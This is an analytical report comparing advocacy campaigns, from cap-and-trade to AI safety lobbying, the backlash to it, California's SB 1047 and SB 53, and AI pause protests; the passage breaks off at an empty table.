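Neither of Insulate Britain's demands became policy, and the government responded by planning heavier penalties for disruptive protesters. A spokesperson nevertheless said in The Eco Experts' *Half of Brits disagree with the protest tactics of Insulate Britain* that the government and the opposition had both since promised to insulate homes. Rising energy bills could also explain those promises. The harm to the group's popularity is much clearer than its effect on housing policy.

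### The climate bill that cooperation could not pass

The American environmentalists who wanted a climate law in 2009 avoided this kind of fight. Several large environmental groups had joined corporate chief executives in the US Climate Action Partnership, which negotiated a "cap and trade" plan, under which the government would limit carbon emissions, tighten the limit over time, and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to vote against it, so the partnership needed some Republican votes. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains that the partnership expected its business members to win those votes. It concentrated on making deals in Congress rather than on energising its own supporters.

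The plan worked in the House, which passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, harangued Democratic members of Congress at public meetings, and opponents paid for advertisements aimed at senators. Republicans who had once favoured limits on carbon, including John McCain, backed away. In July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate gave up because no version of the bill could get close to the 60 votes it needed.

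The political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the strategy. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), she argues that the partnership bargained as if Republicans still wanted expert solutions to shared problems. By 2009 Republicans had more to fear from conservative activists and donors than they could gain by pleasing a few large companies, and the environmental groups had no comparable force outside Washington. She thinks the attempt also left its opponents angrier and better organised. If she is right, a campaign can provoke countermobilisation, meaning organisation and spending by its opponents, without using confrontational tactics.

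Skocpol compares the climate bill with President Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. The health reformers also offered industry favorable terms, but they had built a network of supporters across the states that pressed Congress from the left.

Many environmentalists gave Skocpol other explanations for the climate bill's failure. Some blamed the recession, and others blamed Obama for putting health care first. She replies that health reform passed during the same recession, and that Obama was rounding up House votes for the climate bill months before he did so for health reform.

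A stronger reply to Skocpol is that a bigger environmental movement might not have won the votes the climate bill needed. Health reform passed the Senate with 60 votes from Democrats and their independent allies, and no Republican support. The climate bill could never have passed that way, as she acknowledges, because of the Democrats from coal and oil states. It is hard to see how a bigger movement would have won over one of those Democrats, or a Republican who feared the Tea Party. Even in health reform, Congress dropped the government-run insurance plan that the health network had campaigned for. Skocpol gives good reasons why the companies couldn't deliver the votes for the climate bill, but she does not reject bargaining and still expects compromises with business to be necessary.

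The Tea Party used confrontation and got the outcome it wanted, but again, confrontation may not have been the cause. The Senate might have rejected the climate bill even if those public meetings had all been calm.

### What made the difference

Five campaigns are too few to establish a rule, especially since people remember famous victories and forget the protests that led nowhere. Still, it seems to matter whether the target can grant the demand. Health officials could, without waiting for Congress, change how AIDS patients got drugs. A hotel company can promise cage-free eggs, but the owners of its franchised hotels often buy their own supplies. In several markets, those hotels report cage-free rates 20 to 50 percentage points below those of hotels the company manages itself, according to Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation*. The companies behind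 the climate bill had even less control over Republican senators.

The demand also has to be practical. Removing cages is a single change that outsiders can check. Animal welfare groups have also persuaded companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which has five requirements, including a switch to slower-growing breeds. Companies had met only 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025. The Dutch chicken industry as a whole has gone beyond that standard, which Faunalytics attributes to cooperation between farmers, processors and shops.

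Movements that depend on public sympathy need to keep their own supporters from violence. In Albany, Georgia, in 1962, the police chief held his officers back. When some people in a crowd threw bricks and bottles at them, the *New York Times* put it on the front page. King called off further protests and declared a day of penance. Wasow also cites a worldwide comparison of campaigns in which about 53% of nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with about 26% of violent ones.

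Someone must also be ready to negotiate when the target gives way. ACT UP had its treatment committee for this, and animal welfare groups generally talk to a company before they shame it. But the climate partnership had plenty of credible negotiators and still failed, so they are not enough on their own.

Favourable public opinion at the start seems to help less reliably. Most American shoppers say they would rather buy cage-free eggs, so campaigners can more easily threaten a company's reputation. But AIDS activists won changes when much of the public was hostile to gay men, because the officials they pressed did not have to face voters. Skocpol similarly argues that opponents of the climate bill drew their strength from their hold on the Republican Party and did not need the general public's agreement.

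AI policy shares some of these features. A company can agree to let inspectors examine its models, and a legislature can require it to, though the record on eggs suggests that someone would have to check whether companies kept voluntary promises. No single company or government can grant a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and each can answer that its rivals would carry on. Like ACT UP, AI safety advocates have technical experts who can negotiate over details. PauseAI can forbid its members to break the law, but no organisation can control a stranger with a Molotov cocktail. Public opinion on AI is less settled than opinion on civil rights was. It helped the marchers at Selma and the patients outside the FDA that they could show the public people who were already suffering. The catastrophe that AI safety advocates most want to prevent has not happened, so they have no victims to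 present, whereas child-safety groups can bring bereaved parents to a hearing.

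## Why did quiet influence by AI safety advocates provoke a backlash?

Advocates can make enemies even when they avoid confrontation. For years AI safety advocates worked mostly out of public view, raising money, paying for experts to work in government offices and sitting on company boards. From 2023, journalists, software developers and eventually White House officials described this work as a bid for power.

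### Ngo's explanation

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo argued that people were reacting to how much power AI safety advocates gained, regardless of the advocates' intentions. Ngo was a researcher at OpenAI and sympathetic to the advocates' worries.

Ngo begins by calling the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, gives jobs and grants to people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research and AI models from being released. The term describes the effect of these actions, whether or not the motives are selfish. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thinks AI safety groups do more than most because their members judge actions by results, believe that time is short and that others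 won't act, and recruit heavily from like-minded elites. He offers no measurements to support the comparison.

Outsiders also can't verify motives. Someone who seeks a job in a senator's office to prevent a catastrophe will say much the same things as someone who just wants influence. So people look at who would gain power, and they resist if the shift seems large, even when the arguments for a policy are good. Ngo considers this a useful habit, because people often invent arguments to justify what benefits them.

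He predicts the resistance will grow. Advocates had little competition for control over AI while few people thought it mattered. As AI becomes more important, he expects people who are extremely good at winning power struggles to compete for that control too.

Ngo suggests that advocates focus on legitimacy and competence. To build legitimacy, they should inform the public and help design safeguards that stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. They should also care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because competent people will notice the risks as the evidence grows. He later added that advocates should stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" that things go well, because people with that attitude try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, meet resistance, and respond by seeking more control.

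The theory is hard to test because almost any opposition can look like resistance to power. It is most convincing in cases where critics objected specifically to who was gaining control and might otherwise have accepted the policy.

### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer was then leading Congress's work on AI regulation, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that each of his three main Senate allies had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

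Critics called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant risks and away from rules that would immediately restrict the companies. AI ethics advocates had long complained about this shift in attention, so the story deepened distrust among people who also wanted regulation. The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies.

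That December, members of the House science committee also raised concerns in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that they were worried about the influence of research from groups like RAND. RAND, a think tank, had advised on President Biden's executive order and had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI.

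But policy barely changed, and the press coverage hurt the advocates' reputation much more than their access. In February 2024, three of the letter's signers asked for an extra $10 million for the same institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The fellowship also continued. By 2025, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs it, had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

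### The removal of Sam Altman

Safety advocates had also sought influence inside AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism.

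The board gave almost no further explanation. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

Because OpenAI's directors said so little about why they dismissed Sam Altman, others supplied a motive. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed their "religion" of effective altruism, and many commentators treated the affair as a failed coup by people afraid of AI. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, publicly gave her own reasons that May, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, but the coup story had already been circulating for six months.

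Ngo's theory explains why outsiders assumed the worst, but it explains the employees' revolt less well. Many employees trusted Altman, and they also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. No law changed as a result, but there was a lasting effect on the company, where advocates lost two of the few people with the formal power to overrule management.

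### The dispute over open models

The quarrel with open-source developers did more damage to the advocates' policies. It is about releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Some safety advocates therefore wanted to restrict the release of weights for the most capable models.

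Many developers thought this sounded like a plan to let a few companies own the technology. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a statement in October 2023 arguing that openness makes AI safer and warning against concentrated control. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which releases open models. Accelerationists also argued for openness, and open-source developers later joined the opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill.

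The critics largely won on open weights. Biden's executive order had required the Commerce Department to study them, and in July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor them without restricting them. A year later, the Trump administration's AI plan encouraged companies to release them.

In replies to readers, Ngo argued that hostility to open source was perhaps the main reason the accelerationists grew from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. A common enemy makes it easier to form a movement, and he knew libertarians who had moved towards the accelerationists because of it.

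Collman, replying to Ngo, doubts that advocates could have avoided the clash. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had already compared open release to giving everyone nuclear weapons, and no advocacy group could have stopped him. Mike Levine objects more broadly in another forum discussion, arguing that the advocates' pursuit of influence only "activated and organized" an opposition that already existed, because companies had commercial reasons to resist regulation and some people in the industry disliked any form of it.

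Levine is probably right that Meta and the investors would have fought restrictions on their products however politely the advocates proposed them. He is less convincing about independent developers and academics. Many of them feared that a few companies would control AI, as many safety advocates do. If advocates had taken that worry seriously from the start, they might have kept some of these people neutral.

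### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative site, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

In October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay urging people to admit that AI could threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

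The dispute was partly about who should make the rules. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described it as a fight over state laws as much as federal ones. Anthropic had opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which Congress dropped that summer. It had also backed a new California law that Sacks disliked. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a long statement that used Vice President JD Vance's words against Sacks. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm owns a stake in it, so his praise would do little to reassure sceptics.

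In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sacks's accusation had little to do with the order, since the administration had wanted to override those laws before Clark published his essay. But the accusation gave supporters of that policy a reason to dismiss safety warnings without examining them.

Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, according to Fortune (2026). The following month, Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission, and that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

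A company that slows down alone can't stop its rivals from overtaking it, so Amodei had a reason to want rules that bind everyone. The complaint about evaluators is stronger. If the people who fund an evaluator also own shares in a company it inspects, they have a conflict of interest even if every report is honest. Ngo noticed a similar problem in 2024, when he wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation would increase the community's power, because its members would help decide which models to allow.

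The economic part of the charge is only partly convincing. Townhall's opinion article argues that a large company can easily pay for audits and a start-up can't. That is true of many regulations, although lawmakers can exempt small developers. But the article names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, and Meta can afford audits, having made over $60 billion in profit last year. Meta has more reason to fear rules against open models, which would revive the dispute over weights.

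### Would the backlash have come anyway?

Readers of Ngo's post quickly pointed out that he worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any advocacy group and would benefit if advocates sought less influence over it. After they complained, Ngo added a note about his employer. His job doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check it carefully.

Companies seem to face little backlash for doing the same thing. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy gave for that year's fellows. Ngo replies that people already expect companies to seek power, and distrust them largely for that reason. That explains why the fellows made a better news story. But a distrusted company still has customers, revenue and jobs to offer a senator's state, while an advocate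 who offers mainly advice loses much more when people stop believing the advice is disinterested.

A later review of Ngo's post on the same forum makes a more serious objection. The reviewer argues that almost any issue that attracts enough attention in the American electoral system will divide the parties, and that advocates have to accept some polarisation, however cooperative they are, because they need attention to get laws passed. The 2026 debate only partly supports this. Trump and Sacks did turn against the safety advocates, but populists on the right also wanted restrictions on AI, so opinion had not simply sorted along party lines.

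### What disclosure and open argument can repair

Disclosure works best against a charge of secrecy. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but Open Philanthropy (2022) listed its grant of $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows on its website. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the institute takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies.

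Those answers did not settle the matter. When the Washington Examiner covered the fellowship in 2025, it drew on profiles that Horizon itself had published. Two of them mentioned work on export controls on advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, so voters who could find out who paid the fellow still could not find out what work the fellow had done.

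Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to the arrangement itself because fellows may work on policies their funders have an interest in. More disclosure can't resolve that objection. Horizon could keep fellows away from those subjects, or Congress could pay for its own experts. Zwetsloot also told the Chronicle that government needs this expertise permanently in-house.

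Opponents can even find material in published records. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI, and several advocacy groups shared it within minutes. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, searched the published grants of a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and found that the fund had recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose staff had helped to spread the warning. The newsletter concluded that such groups were not independent of the company, though it admitted that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. A fair-minded reader could use the same records to see how far the accusation went beyond the evidence.

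Arguing openly helps with a different suspicion, that advocates are hiding what they want. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalls that some people advised ControlAI to talk to British lawmakers about "current issues" instead of the risk of extinction. Parliamentarians have since backed its campaign, which shows that many politicians will listen to warnings about extinction, though a vaguer message might have won over more of them.

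Openness helps advocates less when they would profit from the policy. In November 2026, weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. He also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but outsiders can't tell how much this one cost. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, dismissed the whole plan as self-interest. Amodei proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test frontier models. According to the post, those organisations would be ones Anthropic's backers already fund.

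## Why did one California AI bill fail and the next one pass?

Critics of California's SB 1047 also called it regulatory capture, even though Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

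The legislature treated the two bills much alike. The Senate approved the final version of SB 1047 by 29 votes to 9 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the final version of SB 53 by 29 to 8. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly votes for SB 1047, and its *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 for SB 53. Both bills had passed their first Senate votes with almost no opposition, SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, though the SB 53 vote came in May 2025, before Wiener added the bill's main safety duties. The main question is therefore why Newsom signed SB 53 but not SB 1047.

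### What each bill required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Nobody knew of a model that large when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill in June. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

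SB 53 contains no such prohibition. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company can change its framework, and apparently can even weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

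| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million | Those using over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
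| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud computing providers | Had to check customers who bought enough power to train a covered model | No duties |
| New state regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
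| Whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing power | Yes | Yes |

A company that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for its first offence under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalties applied only when a violation had caused harm or put public safety in imminent danger, while under SB 53 a company can be fined simply for failing to publish a required document.

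### How SB 1047 gained its opponents

The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, a youth-led group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit. In spring 2024, a "host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Business associations already opposed it. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, called the bill's duties infeasible and argued that the federal government should handle AI safety.

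Some early objections were to faults in the text. One draft exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous abilities. CalChamber pointed out that nobody could know this until the model existed. The Assembly committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it, but the duties then applied to every covered model. The committee also made outside audits compulsory, so the revised bill was no more attractive to business.

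Open-source developers worried most about the shutdown requirement. They couldn't switch off copies of a model that other people had downloaded, so they feared the bill would make open release illegal. The committee clarified in June that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled, which addressed the fear that every downloaded model would need a "kill switch." But developers still had to take reasonable steps to stop modified copies of their models from causing critical harm, which is hard to do once the weights are public.

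Start-ups had a similar reason to oppose the bill, though it covered hardly any of them. Few could spend $100 million on training a model, but many built products on open models from companies such as Meta. If the bill discouraged Meta from releasing its next model, they would not be able to build on it for free. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter against the bill. Some opponents also warned that developers could go to prison, because an earlier version required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

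It became easier for Democrats to oppose the bill without siding with venture capitalists against a safety law in August, when Fei-Fei Li, a respected Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that it would harm academic research and open-source development. She still warned of a kill switch, although the committee had narrowed that requirement two months earlier. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it and cited Li.

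Critics also attacked the people behind the bill. They called it a plot by large AI companies to shut out competitors, and some kept saying so after three of the largest had opposed it. They also accused Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he had a stake in a start-up that tested AI for safety. Hendrycks gave up the stake. Supporters of the bill made similar attacks, pointing out that Li had founded a company worth over $1 billion with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the public campaign against the bill. These financial interests were worth disclosing, but they don't affect whether the shutdown clause would have hurt open-source developers.

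Wiener could meet objections to the bill's text by changing it. Lawmakers amended SB 1047 ten times, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the August changes were meant to make it "more palatable to Silicon Valley". They removed the threat of criminal prosecution for perjury and a planned state agency, leaving oversight to a nine-member board. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would be safe.

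The changes won over one major company, Anthropic, which had criticised the earlier version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. So did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In a poll with wording agreed on by people from both sides, 62% of Californians supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

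### The veto and the panel that followed

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for anything risky, and so applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep up with the technology.

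CalChamber (2024) thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Many supporters thought Newsom's reasons were a pretext and that he had given in to rich investors who had donated to his campaigns. That may partly explain the veto, but it doesn't explain why the next bill passed, since California had rich technology investors in 2025 as well.

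On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help the state develop better safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). This effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Li, whose criticism had badly damaged SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

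Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan to give academics and start-ups publicly owned computing power. In June, the working group published its report. The group found growing evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks or escape human control. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models. The group did not endorse any bill, but Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations.

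Lawmakers made further concessions by dropping the independent audits that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required from 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The changes were so extensive that the bill had to return to committee for another hearing on 11 September, as the committee's chair explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

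Encode, which co-sponsored both bills, said that Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments to the second bill before it reached the governor, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener also thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, but the Center for AI Safety's political arm did not. The Secure AI Project replaced it as the third sponsor. The list of supporters published by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) included unions, safety groups, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. In a letter to the legislature, it said the law would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and contrasted this with SB 1047's "prescriptive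 technical mandates". No major AI developer appeared on the committee's list of opponents. Several trade associations did, although CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would drop their opposition if lawmakers made further changes.

### What changed Newsom's mind

The most obvious explanation is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. Newsom had complained about strict standards, and SB 53 lets companies set their own. In the month before his 2024 veto, he also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, which suggests he might have signed a disclosure bill about frontier AI then if the legislature had sent him one.

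New York provides a partial check on this explanation. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also required safety frameworks and incident reports but set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut those fines to $1 million and $3 million. So a second Democratic governor wanted a weaker law, and the politics of 2025 were not enough to get the stronger one signed.

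Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 can't explain why he signed SB 53. He had said it was wrong to regulate only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues. The trade associations raised this problem, quoting the working group's own warning that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build powerful models, and that rules based on a developer's size may miss them.

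Newsom's complaint about adaptability holds up little better. SB 1047's board could have changed which models the law covered, while under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature. A more charitable reading is that Newsom objected to a badly drawn threshold when it triggered expensive duties but could accept one that triggered mostly paperwork. If so, the bills' content still explains his change of mind, because SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies.

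The new process probably also helped. Signing SB 1047 would have meant accepting a policy that Newsom's allies were publicly attacking. With SB 53, he could say he was acting on advice he had requested. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the report a "roadmap". Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law moved towards the principles in their report. That made it hard for other Democrats to cite Li against SB 53, as Pelosi had done against SB 1047 the year before.

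The report deserves only some of the credit for SB 53's passage, because the bill departs from it where companies objected. The working group had stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety practices, but lawmakers removed the bill's audit requirement. New York got its law without first asking a panel of critics to write a report, though Hochul could use SB 53 as a model. California's panel may have helped more by giving influential critics a part in the outcome than through its ideas.

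The companies' positions changed less than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 suggests. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 despite Anthropic's cautious support, so the company's approval was not enough. OpenAI, Google and Meta changed more, fighting SB 53 less openly than SB 1047. Much of this presumably followed from the bill's content, since companies have little reason to fight a law that requires what they already do. Encode made the same point in support of the bill, saying that SB 53 "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies".

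The politics had changed too. In the veto message, Newsom pointed to work at the federal AI Safety Institute. A year later Donald Trump was president, and Newsom's announcement of the signing included a complaint that the federal government had failed to enact a sensible AI policy. Congress had also just dropped a plan to stop states from regulating AI. A Democratic governor could now present a state law as filling a gap left by Washington. But Newsom had written in 2024 that California might need to act alone, so the change of president strengthened his case for a position he already held.

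Comparing the two California bills can't show how much each change contributed, because the changes happened together and influenced one another. The report made a narrower bill easier to defend, and the narrower bill provoked the companies less. To separate these effects, we would need to know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024, or SB 1047 in 2025 after a year of working with its critics. New York's experience makes it unlikely that he would have signed SB 1047 unchanged in 2025, which is the best reason to rank the change in content first.

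### Did moderation help?

Some supporters of a pause in AI development argue instead that SB 1047 was already moderate and the industry attacked it anyway, so advocates gain nothing by asking for little. They would rather demand what they think is necessary and build a movement strong enough to win it.

The bill was more moderate than its reputation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its requirements "not onerous" and said they broadly matched what companies already claimed to do. People kept warning about a kill switch after the clause that had prompted the warning was gone. Wiener's amendments could satisfy people who objected to particular words, but opponents who wanted no state law at all had no reason to be satisfied. They could keep repeating the old objections to people who hadn't read the new text.

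But the bill looked less moderate to a company that might have to cancel a release. Unlike SB 53, it would have given the state power over whether some models could be sold. The sponsors did not always sound conciliatory either. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the director of Economic Security California Action said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable". The following year, Wiener asked for less in SB 53. Several trade associations still opposed it outright, but others said they could accept it with amendments. It became law, and its moderation probably helped.

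Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a moderate law, and Leading the Future still spent heavily against him when he ran for Congress. Legislators who sponsor even a disclosure law may therefore need allies who will defend them at the next election.

SB 53 may also have passed because SB 1047 had come first. Radical demands did not help moderates in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, but Newsom and the companies were choosing between laws. A duty to publish safety plans looked mild after a bill with release bans and large penalties, and Anthropic drew that contrast explicitly in its letter. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI, and his veto led to the working group.

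The first bill may instead have wasted a year. After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, suggested that advocates split it into smaller bills, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which is close to what Wiener did. If advocates had started with those, they might have had their law in 2024 and made fewer enemies among open-source developers. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have paid attention to a modest, uncontroversial transparency bill.

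## What have protests and violence done to the AI safety movement?

While Wiener was negotiating clauses in Sacramento, a small number of campaigners were protesting outside AI companies' offices. Their marches have grown but are still small. In November 2025 a threat against OpenAI's staff led the company to lock down its headquarters, and in April 2026 an attacker threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Opponents of the movement blamed its warnings about extinction for the attack. It is unclear whether the accusation lost advocates any support or stopped any law from passing.

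### The protests so far

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name. Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

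Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore says she "kicked them out". In 2024 they founded Stop AI, the group that blockaded OpenAI. Stop AI made national news in November 2025, when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A few weeks later Reichstadter was in the county jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

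Two men also went on hunger strike in 2025, Reichstadter outside Anthropic's headquarters and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi demanded a freeze on AI development. His strike brought him public attention, and in 2026 he organised two marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race.

A PauseAI protest in London in summer 2025 had attracted only a few dozen people. The main marches of 2026 were larger.

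| Date | Route | Turnout | What the marchers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
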